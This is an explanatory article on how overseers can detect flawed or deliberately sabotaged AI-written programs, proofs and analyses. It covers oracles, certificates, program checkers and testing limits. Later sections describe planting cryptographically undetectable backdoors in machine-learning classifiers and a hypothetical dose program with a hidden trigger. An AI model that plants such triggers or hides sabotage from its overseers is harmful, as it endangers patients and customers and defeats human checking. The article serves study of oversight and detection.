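# Recognizing flawed or sabotaged AI work that exceeds the overseer's competence

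## The problem, and the terms needed to state it

AI systems now write computer programs, mathematical proofs and data analyses that the people responsible for them could not have produced and often cannot follow. The *overseer* is the person or system that decides whether to accept the work, and usually knows less about it than its author does. A flaw, planted or accidental, may go unnoticed until a particular input triggers it. Software engineers, complexity theorists and AI safety researchers have each studied part of the question of when a less skilled overseer can prove that such work is wrong, and when a failure stays invisible even while it happens. Two very small programs show why the answer varies so much between cases.

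### A leap-year program and a dose program

The leap-year program takes a year and returns "yes" if it is a leap year or "no" if it is not. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of research on how language models help to judge software output, uses the same task as its running example. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. For example, 2024 and 2000 are leap years, but 1900 is not. Suppose an AI system writes the program with the single test `year % 4 == 0`, which checks whether the year is divisible by 4. This version is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099, because the only century year in that span, 2000, is divisible by 400. But it wrongly returns "yes" for 2100. An overseer who cannot read code can confirm the error by applying the calendar rule with a calculator.

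The dose program takes a patient's age, weight and kidney function and the name of a drug, and returns a dose. Suppose its author left out the dose reduction that patients with weak kidneys need for one of the drugs. A nurse enters the data of an 82-year-old who weighs 48 kilograms and has weak kidneys, and the program returns 400 milligrams twice a day, which is double the safe dose. An overseer without medical training can look at the patient's data and the dose, run the program again, get the same number, and still not notice the error.

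### Triggers, verdicts and the two gaps

The year 2100 and the 82-year-old's record are both *triggers*, meaning inputs for which a program's hidden flaw makes the output wrong, whether or not anyone notices.

To notice a flaw, the overseer needs something to compare the output with. A *specification* states which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. The calendar rule is a complete specification, and it is short enough to memorize. A *verdict* is the judgement that a particular output is right or wrong, and a *test oracle* is whatever supplies the verdict, such as a rule, a second program or an expert. For most real programs, nobody has the right answers in advance and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort, a difficulty testers call the *oracle problem*.

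Mughal and Bilal sort oracles by what one would point to in defending the verdict. For the dose program, that could be a hospital's written dosing guideline, which is a specification anyone can inspect. A second dose program can serve as a reference, but a disagreement between the two only establishes that at least one of them is wrong. The comparison is also less informative if the same AI model wrote both, since both may contain the same mistake. The overseer could also ask a language model whether 400 milligrams is right, but if the model answers from its own training, there is nothing outside the model to appeal to when someone disputes the answer. Some failures, such as a crash or a dose of minus 5 milligrams, can be recognized without any medical source. In just over half of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, the oracle used no specification. Their ranking of sources is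 a conceptual argument about what can support a verdict, and they did not measure which kind of oracle errs more often.

A *cheap witness* is a short piece of evidence that lets the overseer confirm a flaw with little work and little skill. The number 2100 is a cheap witness against the leap-year program for anyone who has the calendar rule. Even if the number came from a rival company or an AI system with a record of lying, a few divisions would settle the matter. To *certify* a claim is to establish it by a check that the overseer can carry out without trusting the author of the work. An overseer who believes that every fourth year is a leap year would approve the program's answer for 2100, so the number is useless to them. Whether something is a cheap witness therefore depends on who has to check it and what they have at hand. The 82-year-old's record alone is not a witness for a layperson,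 but the record together with the relevant line of a dosing guideline might be.

An overseer has a *search gap* when they could recognize the failure if shown it but cannot find a trigger. Someone who tests the leap-year program on every year of their own lifetime has this gap and will find no error. An overseer has a *verdict gap* when they have the input and the output but cannot tell that the output is wrong, as with the 82-year-old's dose. The two gaps need different remedies. Faster computers or a clever bug finder can close a search gap, even if the overseer does not trust the bug finder. They don't help with a verdict gap, because each further test produces another number that the overseer cannot assess. An oracle does help, and a pharmacist looking at the same screen may have no gap at all. An overseer can also have both gaps, for instance if the dose program errs only for one rare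 combination of age and drug.

### One bad input against all inputs

Suppose *P*(*x*) is the output of a program *P* on an input *x*, and *S*(*x*, *y*) is the statement that *y* is an acceptable output for *x*. The program is correct if *S*(*x*, *P*(*x*)) holds for every *x*. A single trigger, an *x* for which it fails, makes the program wrong, however many other runs succeed. The leap-year program, for example, is wrong even though it passes on all 199 years from 1901 to 2099.

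Showing that a program is right means covering every input, and running it on all of them is rarely practical. If the leap-year program accepts any whole number that fits into 64 bits, a standard size in computing, it has about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion per second would need more than 580 years. It would also need a correct answer to compare with each output.

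The other way is to reason about the program. A corrected version that tests whether the year is divisible by 4, 100 and 400 can depend only on the year's remainder when divided by 400. Two years that are 400 apart therefore always get the same answer, both from the program and under the calendar rule, so checking 400 consecutive years covers every year. (Starting from 2001, the same checks would catch the faulty version at 2100, 2200 and 2300.) This argument is short, but unlike checking the program's answer for 2100, it requires someone to read the code to know that it applies, and the overseer may lack that skill.

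Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has names for this asymmetry in families of yes-or-no questions. A family belongs to the class *NP* if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly, and to *coNP* if every "no" answer does. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), complexity theorist Lance Fortnow asks whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A list of 300 names is short evidence for "yes", since the checker only has to look up 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. Nobody knows of short evidence that would always exist for "no", either, because a record of every group that failed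 would be as long as the search itself.

Questions about hidden flaws can be classified in the same way, provided that the program runs quickly and the specification is easy to apply. "Does this program err on some year of at most twenty digits?" is an NP question, because a year on which it errs is evidence for "yes". The opposite question, "Is this program right on every such year?", is a coNP question, because the same year is evidence for "no". The overseer hopes the program is right, but nobody knows a form of short evidence for this that exists for every correct program. Particular programs may have such evidence, as the corrected leap-year program does in the argument about remainders.

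A third class, *P*, holds the questions that a computer can answer quickly with no evidence supplied. If P equals NP, then evidence that can be checked quickly can also be found quickly. Whether they are equal is still an open problem as of December 2026, though *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe they differ. Most also expect NP and coNP to differ, which would mean that some questions have short evidence for only one answer. But these classes describe how effort grows in the worst case. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that P could differ from NP while existing software does well on the problems people care about. The theory therefore does not imply that the trigger of any given flaw must be hard to find.

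*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) extended the distinction from computers to human judges. Tasks that people can do themselves correspond to P, and tasks whose results people can judge correspond to NP. In the paper's notation, *H*(*q*, *x*) is the judge's decision on a question *q*, given a witness *x*. A search gap is a difficulty in finding *x*. A verdict gap is a defect in *H*, and then no *x* helps, because the theory assumes that *H* is reliable. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the human to detect. They gave the example of a move chosen by AlphaZero, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level. A novice can see the board and the move, but judging whether the move is good requires being roughly as strong as AlphaZero. Their proposal of a debate between AI systems is one of several schemes in which a weaker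 party, the *verifier*, checks the claims of a stronger party, the *prover*.

### What counts as a failure

A failure of a program is an input on which its behavior violates the specification. Behavior has to include more than the printed answer. If the dose program returned correct doses but also copied each patient's record to a stranger's server, it would still satisfy a specification that covered only the doses.

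The notion of a trigger fits a proof less well because a proof takes no input. A proof fails if one of its steps does not follow from what came before. The nearest thing to a trigger is a counterexample to the theorem, but there may not be one, since a faulty proof can have a true conclusion. In that case the evidence is the bad step itself, and an overseer may need years of training to see that it is bad. A *proof assistant* such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, can find the bad step instead. The remaining risk is that the formal theorem is not the theorem the author announced. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) is concerned with this risk rather than with bugs in Lean, since someone may translate a statement into Lean incorrectly, and Lean would then verify a proof of something else. The overseer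 therefore still has to compare the English statement with the Lean version.

A data analysis fails when the data do not support its conclusion. The cause may be a programming error, such as a script that reads missing ages as zero, a poor choice of statistical method, a selection of cases that favors the conclusion, or invented data. Verdict gaps are common because the analyst usually runs the script once, on one data set, and nobody knows the right answer beforehand. An overseer can sometimes test the script by making up data sets with a known answer, such as two groups that do not differ, and running the script on them. If it reports a difference far more often than chance allows, the overseer has found a fault without knowing anything about the real data. This test can reveal a faulty script but cannot detect invented data.

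### Sabotage and honest error

*Sabotage* is a flaw put in on purpose. The missing century rule could be sabotage by an author who wanted some system to fail in 2100, or the author could have forgotten the rule. The code and the trigger are the same in both cases, so evidence of motive has to come from elsewhere, such as records of how the author did the work.

Whether a flaw is deliberate or accidental, the overseer should reject or repair the work. Motive matters more for how far to trust the same author's other work, and it also changes the search for flaws. Experienced testers know where honest mistakes tend to occur and try cases such as century years, but a saboteur can choose to put a flaw where they are unlikely to look. The extreme case is a *backdoor*, a planted flaw that acts only on triggers chosen by whoever planted it. A dose program with a backdoor might double the dose for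 a patient whose record number is one particular string of twenty digits, and compute every other dose correctly. Testing with ordinary patient records would almost certainly miss it.

### How much of this work AI systems produce

AI systems already write most of the new code at some large companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval. People still have to review much of this code. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*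 (2026) analyzed records from 718 firms and found that reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision after firms adopted AI coding agents.

Research is moving the same way. Anthropic also describes a project from April 2026 in which AI agents designed and ran every experiment on an open problem in AI safety, while people chose the problem and the scoring rule. In mathematics, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems on October 6, 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of the company's ChatGPT Pro service. The release included Lean versions of many, but not all, of the proofs.

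## When a triggering input proves cheaply that a program is wrong

Let *A* be a program that someone suspects of being faulty (*P* would invite confusion with the complexity class P), and let *S*(*x*, *y*) again be the statement that *y* is an acceptable output for *x*. Then "*A* is faulty" means

∃*x* ¬*S*(*x*, *A*(*x*)),

or in words, there is an input *x* for which *S*(*x*, *A*(*x*)) fails. Any trigger makes this statement true, but it is a cheap witness only if the overseer can see that it does.

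### Four conditions for a cheap witness

Suppose a stranger sends the overseer an input and claims that the program fails on it. The overseer can confirm the claim only if they can enter the input, run the program, judge the output and decide whether a bad output counts against the program.

A triggering input has to be short to prove with little effort that a program is wrong. The year 2100 takes a second to type. But if a billing program goes wrong only after processing three years of invoices, someone first has to cut those down to the few that cause the error.

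The run has to be repeatable, or the overseer has only the stranger's word for what happened. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, calls a test *flaky* if it can give different outcomes on the same program, and distinguishes two causes. One is chance, as when the outcome depends on which of two parallel processes finishes first. The other is leftover state. For example, someone who types "1+1" into a calculator twice without clearing it gets the result of 1+11+1. Böhme's remedy for leftover state is to save the program's entire environment and restore it before each run, so the witness consists of the input and the saved state. A program that draws random numbers needs a similar record of those numbers. If the overseer can only reach the program on its author's server, the author can change the program between the complaint and the check.

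The overseer must also be able to evaluate *S* for this input and output, which may take computing power or expert knowledge. A layperson looking at the 82-year-old's dose, for example, lacks that knowledge.

Finally, the overseer has to accept *S* as the right standard. The faulty leap-year program exactly follows the rule of the Julian calendar, which several Orthodox churches still use. Its author could answer the complaint about 2100 by calling the program a correct Julian calendar. The trigger would then prove only that the program does not follow the Gregorian rule, and the two sides would still disagree about which calendar the customer ordered. All four conditions held in 1994 for the division error in Intel's Pentium chip, so an outsider could prove the flaw to anyone able to check a division by multiplying.

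### Why the question is often in NP, and when it is harder

As with the leap-year program, the question of whether *A* is faulty is in NP as long as the inputs have a limited length, *A* runs quickly and *S* is quick to evaluate. This holds however tangled the code is, because an overseer can check a trigger by running *A* once and evaluating *S* once, without reading the code.

If a program runs forever on some input, watching it for a week doesn't prove that it won't stop the next day. When the specification sets a deadline, such as an answer within ten seconds, the overseer can show that the program fails by running it on that input until the deadline passes.

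*S* may be hard to evaluate because it contains a search of its own. Take a hospital program that receives a list of absent nurses and returns "yes" if the remaining staff can cover every shift within the working-time rules. A "yes" is acceptable if some schedule *z* works. So the program errs if it returns "yes" for a list on which every schedule breaks a rule:

∃*x* ∀*z*: *A*(*x*) = "yes", and schedule *z* breaks a rule for the list *x*.

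Here the trigger alone is not enough, because an overseer who has the list of absences still has to rule out every possible schedule. Complexity theorists place questions of this form ("there is an *x* such that for all *z*") on the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a sequence of classes that starts with NP and coNP and adds one more switch between "there is" and "for all" at each level. Nobody knows of a kind of short evidence that always exists for such questions, and most theorists expect that there is none.

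A wrong "no" from the same program is much easier to expose. It means there is a list *x* for which the program returned "no", and there is a schedule *z* that works for *x*. These two "there is" claims combine into one, with the list and schedule together as the evidence, so the question stays in NP. The hospital could also make a wrong "yes" easy to expose by requiring the program to print a schedule with every "yes". *S* would then require only that the printed schedule obey the rules, which a clerk can check.

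### Satisfiability

The best-known example of this asymmetry in computer science is *satisfiability*, the problem of whether a logical formula can be true. The formula consists of clauses such as "*a* or not *b*", whose variables are each true or false. An assignment of truth values satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. To check a chip, designers write a formula that is satisfiable exactly if the chip can misbehave, then run a program called a *SAT solver* on it. An answer of "unsatisfiable" implies that the chip cannot misbehave, so if that answer is wrong, it could let a defect through.

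Suppose a solver receives the formula

(*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or *b*) and (*a* or not *b*)

and returns "unsatisfiable". The formula together with the assignment "*a* true, *b* true" proves the solver wrong, because each of the three clauses contains something true. For a formula with a million clauses a computer does the same check in one pass.

With a fourth clause, (not *a* or not *b*), the formula becomes unsatisfiable. Suppose the solver now returns "satisfiable". The overseer could show that this is wrong by trying all four assignments, but 100 variables would have more than 10<sup>30</sup> assignments. A proof by *resolution* is sometimes shorter. Resolution combines two clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation, into a clause without that variable. Here the proof takes three steps: the first two clauses give "*b*", the last two give "not *b*", and these two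 results give a contradiction.

Other proofs are far longer. In *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT*, Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2024) give the example of the pigeonhole formulas, which assert that n + 1 pigeons can fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. The shortest resolution proof that this is impossible grows exponentially with the size of the formula, even though the impossibility is obvious to a person. Proof systems that can count have short proofs of the same fact, but no system has short, quickly checkable proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas unless NP equals coNP. Czerner and colleagues report that proofs from current solvers can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and in extreme cases hundreds of terabytes, which is a problem for a customer who wants to check a powerful server's answer on a laptop.

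The SAT Competition, a contest between solvers, shows why users want proofs of "unsatisfiable" answers. The rules of SAT Competition (2014) disqualified a solver if it returned "unsatisfiable" for a formula that another solver had proved satisfiable. This rule catches the error only when a rival finds a satisfying assignment. If every solver wrongly returns "unsatisfiable", nobody notices. A user who sees only the answer "unsatisfiable" also can't tell whether it is correct or the search stopped too early.

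According to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT*, the organizers have required proofs in the tracks for unsatisfiable formulas since 2013, and they later extended the requirement to everyone in the main track. A few runs in 2014 produced proofs of more than 100 gigabytes and hit the storage limit. SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* now requires a satisfying assignment for every "satisfiable" answer in all tracks and a proof for every "unsatisfiable" answer in the main track. A single wrong answer or wrong proof disqualifies the solver. The proof checker could contain bugs too, so the pipelines listed in SAT Competition's *Output Format* for 2026 use formally verified checkers. The user then has to trust a relatively simple program that rarely changes instead of a large, heavily optimized solver. Running the check takes almost no skill but can take a lot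 of computing.

### When nobody can supply the verdict

A satisfying assignment comes with an undisputed rule for judging it, but most software does not. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the software engineer Elaine Weyuker called a program *non-testable* if no oracle (a way to tell whether its output is correct) exists for it, or if applying the oracle takes too much effort in practice. Some programs are non-testable because people wrote them to find an answer that nobody knew, and others because they print more than anyone can check. Weyuker also counted programs whose tester reaches a wrong verdict because of a mistaken idea of the correct output, like the overseer who believes that every fourth year is a leap year.

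Testers have found several substitutes for the missing verdict. The simplest is to look for failures they can recognize without a specification, such as crashes. *Fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, relies heavily on such failures. Böhme notes that a fuzzer with the right detector can detect a buffer overflow, in which a program writes outside its allotted memory. The same fuzzer may generate an input that gives an attacker administrator rights and not detect it. Any assurance from fuzzing therefore covers only the failures it can detect. It would never flag the 82-year-old's 400 milligrams, because 400 is a well-formed number.

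If two outputs of the same program cannot both be right, the program is faulty, even if nobody knows which one is wrong. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example from version 4.2 of the mathematics software Mathematica. When asked for the smallest *x* that equals both 1 and 2, Mathematica returned 2, and when asked for the largest, it reported that *x* could grow without limit. Anyone who knows basic arithmetic can see that both answers violate the conditions in the question.

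With a SAT solver, the overseer can avoid the long proof by looking for contradictions in the solver's outputs. Suppose the solver returns "satisfiable" for a formula *F*, and the overseer suspects an error. The overseer sets the first variable to true, simplifies *F* and runs the solver on the result, then does the same with the variable set to false. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable" both times, the three outputs contradict each other, because any satisfying assignment of *F* must give the variable one of these values. If it returns "satisfiable" for one of them, the overseer keeps that value and moves on to the next variable.

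If *F* is unsatisfiable, this procedure always shows the overseer a failure after at most two runs per variable. Either three of the solver's outputs contradict each other, or every variable has a value and the solver returns "satisfiable" even though a clause is plainly false. The overseer therefore doesn't need a proof that *F* is unsatisfiable. This puts the question of whether a given solver ever errs on formulas up to some length in NP, although wrong "satisfiable" outputs seemed to put it one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

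This works because filling in one variable of a formula gives another formula, which the solver accepts as input. The hospital program accepts lists of absent nurses but not half-finished schedules, so the overseer has no follow-up inputs to try. The procedure also exposes only wrong "satisfiable" answers. A wrong "unsatisfiable" conflicts with other outputs too, but to find the conflict the overseer would have to know which values to fill in, and those values are the satisfying assignment that the solver missed. If a program is wrong in a consistent way, like the leap-year program, its outputs never conflict with each other.

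### Comparing programs and comparing runs

*Differential testing* runs two programs that should agree on the same input. *Metamorphic testing* runs one program on two related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. Yu and Guo (2023), in *Retromorphic Testing*, compare the two methods on a small bug in a program for the discrete Fourier transform, which turns a sequence of measurements, such as sound samples, into the strengths of the frequencies they contain. For *N* measurements *x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub> and so on, the transform is

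*X*<sub>*k*</sub> = Σ<sub>*n*</sub> *x*<sub>*n*</sub> · exp(−2π*i* · *kn*/*N*).

The faulty version has a 1 in the exponent instead of a 2. On the input 1, 0, 1, 0, it returns 2, 1, 0, 0 (with imaginary parts and decimals dropped) instead of the correct output, 2, 0, 2, 0.

Differential testing finds the bug immediately, because a second Fourier program returns a different result. Yu and Guo's metamorphic test uses the fact that adding a constant to the first measurement should add the same constant to every output. When they add 1, the faulty program returns 3, 2, 1, 1, which satisfies the relation. The test misses the bug because the first measurement is numbered *n* = 0. Its exponent is zero whether the programmer typed a 1 or a 2, so the relation does not depend on the faulty part of the formula.

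The same thing can happen with the dose program, which should return the same result whether the nurse enters a patient's weight as 48 kilograms or as 105.8 pounds. An overseer with no medical training can run this test on thousands of made-up patients, and a single mismatch larger than the rounding proves a fault. But the program still passes if every dose is 20% too high, because both runs are too high by the same amount. It also passes if the author left out the reduction for weak kidneys. To catch that flaw, the overseer could require that a patient with weak kidneys get less of this drug than an otherwise identical patient with healthy ones. This is a good test, but the overseer has to know that this drug needs the reduction, and the verdict gap arose because the overseer lacked that knowledge.

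A second dose program would expose both flaws unless it shares them, for instance because both authors worked from the same outdated guideline. Mughal and Bilal rank reference programs by independence, with an independently developed program first, a comparison of whatever programs already exist second, and a consensus among several versions that one language model wrote third. Overseers of AI-written work are likely to have the third kind, since it takes almost no effort to produce.

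Yu and Guo propose a third comparison, in which a second program undoes the first and the result should equal the original input. In the Fourier example, the backward run turns the faulty 2, 1, 0, 0 into 0.75, 0.68, 0.5, 0.32 instead of 1, 0, 1, 0. This reveals the bug even though the same faulty function does both steps. The test misses errors that cancel each other. If the programmer had swapped the plus and minus signs in the exponent, the backward run would have undone the forward one and the test would have passed.

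### Program checkers

The comparisons so far are tricks for particular programs. Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, which appeared in a longer journal version in 1995, turned the idea into a definition with a guarantee. A *program checker* for a problem is a fast program that makes random choices and can run the suspect program *A* as often as it needs. For an input *x*, it must report either that *A*(*x*) is correct or that *A* errs somewhere. *Is Satisfiability Checkable?* (2004), a blog post about the definition, states the two requirements:

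- If *A*(*x*) is wrong, the checker reports an error with high probability.
- If *A* is right on every input, the checker confirms *A*(*x*) with high probability.

If *A* is right on *x* but wrong on some other input, the checker may give either report.

A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, mentions the standard example. Two networks of points and lines, *G* and *H*, are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose *A* is a program that decides whether two networks are isomorphic. If *A* returns "yes" and supplies the relabelling, the checker compares the lines one by one. (If *A* returns only "yes", the checker can work out the relabelling point by point, with follow-up runs like those for the SAT solver.)

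If *A* returns "no", there is no relabelling to inspect, so the checker uses a random test. It secretly tosses a coin to pick *G* or *H*, shuffles the labels of the chosen network, and runs *A* to decide whether the result is isomorphic to *G*. If *G* and *H* are not isomorphic, a correct program returns "yes" exactly when the coin picked *G*. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled *G* looks just like a shuffled *H*, so the output of *A* cannot depend on the coin and matches it only half the time. A program whose "no" is wrong has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

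The checker gets all its evidence from the suspect program and doesn't need a second, trusted one, so it would suit an overseer who cannot solve the problem at all. But a report that *A*(*x*) is correct covers only *x*, so the checker has to run again each time someone uses *A*. The definition of isomorphism is built into the checker, so it cannot detect that the customer wanted something else. It also depends on a mathematical structure that relates the answers for different inputs, and nobody knows how to disguise a patient's data so that a dosing program's answers would reveal its errors.

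Even well-defined problems may lack a checker. According to *Is Satisfiability Checkable?*, isomorphism has one, and so do several classes of problems thought to be much harder than anything in NP. Whether satisfiability has a checker was still an open question in 2004. The follow-up runs can confirm an answer of "satisfiable", but all the known methods for checking "unsatisfiable" seemed to need a program that can count satisfying assignments, which is harder than the task *A* performs.

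### Answers that come with a certificate

A checker can require a program to provide evidence for its answers from the start, instead of trying to get evidence from a program that nobody designed to provide it. According to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, the proposal that programs must prove their answers in a way that users can easily check dates to 1995. A *certifying algorithm* takes an input *x* and returns an output *y* with a certificate *w*. A simple separate program then checks that *w* proves *y* is correct for *x*. A solver that prints satisfying assignments and proofs works this way.

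Some yes-or-no problems have short certificates for both answers. Suppose a program has to decide whether wedding guests can be split between two tables so that no two people who dislike each other sit at the same one. The certificate for "yes" is a seating plan. The certificate for "no" is a ring of an odd number of guests in which neighbors dislike each other, such as Ann, Bob and Carl if all three dislike one another. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, which is impossible with an odd number. Such a ring provably exists whenever no seating plan does. The wedding planner can check either certificate without knowing how the program found it.

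In *Efficient and Proven Verification of Unreliable Hardware Executions of Classic Algorithms*, Gyurova (2015) measured how much faster it can be to check a result than to compute it. She wanted to run programs on fast but unreliable computers and check the results on reliable ones. On instances of practical size, checking a sorted list was about 35 times as fast as sorting it. The factor was about 100,000 for satisfiable formulas and about a million for linear programming, a common method of optimization. She left out unsatisfiable formulas because producing or checking the proof often takes longer than the original solver did.

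Gyurova also found that checkers are easy to get wrong. Most programmers who write a check for a sorting program test whether the output is in order but forget to test whether it contains the same numbers as the input. Their *S* is incomplete, even though everyone understands sorting, and their check would accept 1, 2, 4 as the sorted version of 1, 5, 2. Also testing that each output number occurs in the input is not enough, because 1, 2, 2 would still pass. In her experiments with unreliable hardware, most errors were of the kind that a check of the order alone can miss. Gyurova's solution was to have a tool prove each checker correct for all inputs up to a certain size.

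A dose program could certify its output by printing the line of the guideline it applied and its arithmetic. A nurse could then catch a dose that is 20% too high by redoing the multiplication. But for the 82-year-old, the program might quote the drug's general rule correctly and leave out the exception for weak kidneys. To accept the certificate, the nurse has to know that no exception in the guideline applies to this patient. One quoted line cannot establish this "for all" claim. The program would have to list every exception and explain why it does not apply, and someone would have to confirm that the list is complete.

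### Tests written by language models

Language models now write many of these oracles. In 65 of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, the model writes a test that some other mechanism runs, and in 16 the model itself is the judge. The first arrangement is better for an overseer with little skill, because the overseer can inspect a written test. If a model proposes the test "2100 must return no", the overseer can check it against the leap-year rule instead of trusting the model.

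The value of such a test depends on where the model got the expected output. In 35 of the studies, it comes mainly from a written description of what the program should do. In 17, it comes from the existing code or its tests. A model that reads the faulty leap-year program and records its behavior will write the test "2100 must return yes", and the program will pass. Tests like this can reveal that a later version behaves differently, but they treat every existing bug as correct. In another 17 studies, the expected output comes from what the model learned in training.

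Tests can also be correct but fail to catch a fault. Mughal and Bilal use the leap-year task to illustrate two common kinds of test. One checks that every year the program reports as a leap year is divisible by 4, and the other checks that running the program twice on the same year gives the same result. A correct program passes both, but so does the faulty leap-year program on every input, including 2100. Of the 83 studies, 38 report tests that were missing or too weak to catch the faults they should, while only 11 report tests so strict that they rejected correct behavior. These figures count how many studies mention each problem, not how often it occurs, and the models involved were mostly weaker than those of late 2026.

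An overseer who cannot judge the tests can measure them with *mutation analysis*, which means planting known errors in a program and counting how many the tests catch. Only 13 of the studies used it to check whether their oracles worked, while 52 compared their oracles with existing ones. For the leap-year program, it would be enough to delete the century rule from a correct version and run the tests. If they all pass, they could not have caught the original flaw either.

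## Flaws whose trigger nobody can find by testing

Running a program on random inputs finds common flaws quickly and rare ones almost never. Suppose a flaw makes the output wrong on a fraction *p* of the inputs that a tester draws from. A single test misses it with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The faulty leap-year program gives the wrong answer for three years in every 400. If a tester picks years at random from a span of many centuries, *p* is 0.0075, and 400 tests have only about a 5% chance of missing the flaw. If a flaw affects one input in a million, 400 tests have a 99.96% chance of missing it.

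The formula also gives an upper bound on *p* after *n* tests without a failure. If *p* were above roughly 3/*n*, the probability of seeing no failures would be below 5%, because (1 − 3/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup> is close to *e*<sup>−3</sup>, or 0.05. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the program errs on at most about 3/*n* of inputs. After a thousand clean tests of the dose program, the bound is 0.3%, which would still allow 300 wrong doses a year in a hospital that prescribes 100,000. A bound of one in a million takes three million clean tests, and a pharmacist would have to judge every output.

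This bound holds only if later inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, and a saboteur can choose inputs that don't. A backdoor triggered by one exact pattern of 64 bits has a *p* of 1/2<sup>64</sup>, and trying all such patterns would take about 585 years at the speed assumed for the leap-year program. Searching all twenty-digit record numbers for the one that makes the dose program double the dose would take about 3,200 years. Each further digit multiplies the time by ten and takes no extra effort from the saboteur. Anyone who knows the number can trigger the flaw at will. A doctor who saw the doubled dose would recognize the error, so for the doctor this is purely a search gap.

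An overseer who can read code, or has a bug-finding AI system that can, may spot the trigger without testing, since a twenty-digit number looks out of place in a dose program. Reading helps less when the program is a neural network, which consists of millions or billions of numerical *weights* that nobody wrote by hand.

### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether an inspector could in principle find a backdoor in such a network. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has set aside and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier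 approves it. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

Let *h* be the classifier that an honest training procedure returns. The dishonest procedure returns a classifier *h*′ and a key. The key's owner can use it to quickly turn any input *x* into a nearby input *x*′ on which *h*′ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish *h*′ from *h* noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means the same here as "quickly" in the definition of NP.

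A flaw is *black-box* undetectable if an inspector cannot detect it by running the classifier on inputs of their choice, without looking inside it. It is *white-box* undetectable if the inspector cannot detect it even with the classifier's complete description, including every weight.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a black-box undetectable backdoor exists for every training procedure, provided that *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplication is a common candidate. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is quick, but finding the two factors from 8,051 takes longer, and most cryptographers believe that factoring numbers with many hundreds of digits is infeasible on ordinary computers. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP, which is itself an open problem, but most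 of modern cryptography relies on their existence.

The proof builds on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, no efficient search can find a single input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, even with access to the full code. An inspector who reads the code might still notice that someone has added something suspicious, because this construction does not try to hide it.

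The white-box result covers fewer models, only two types of network with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen features. For one type, the proof assumes the hardness of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers also use for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. For the other, it assumes the hardness of sparse PCA, the statistical problem of finding a faint pattern in random data. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even an inspector who has the weights and the training data cannot tell the result from an honest network.

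Several obvious precautions would not protect the bank. More accuracy tests do not help, because the backdoored classifier is as accurate as an honestly trained one on ordinary applications. A proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure is not enough unless it also covers the source of the random numbers. The bank could supply those numbers itself, but only if it knows which procedure to ask for, and it may not, since it hired the company for its expertise. Further training by the bank may also leave the backdoor intact. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any network can be converted into one of similar size that computes the same function and does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method.

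These proofs show that such backdoors can exist, not that anyone has used one. The white-box proofs also did not cover deep networks, which have many layers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended them to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Here the secret lets its owner change any input substantially while keeping the output almost the same. The weights of clean and backdoored networks follow nearly the same probability distribution, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. That inspector could find a pair of inputs with suspiciously similar outputs by exhaustive search, but clean networks of this kind have such pairs too.

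### What a disclosed trigger proves

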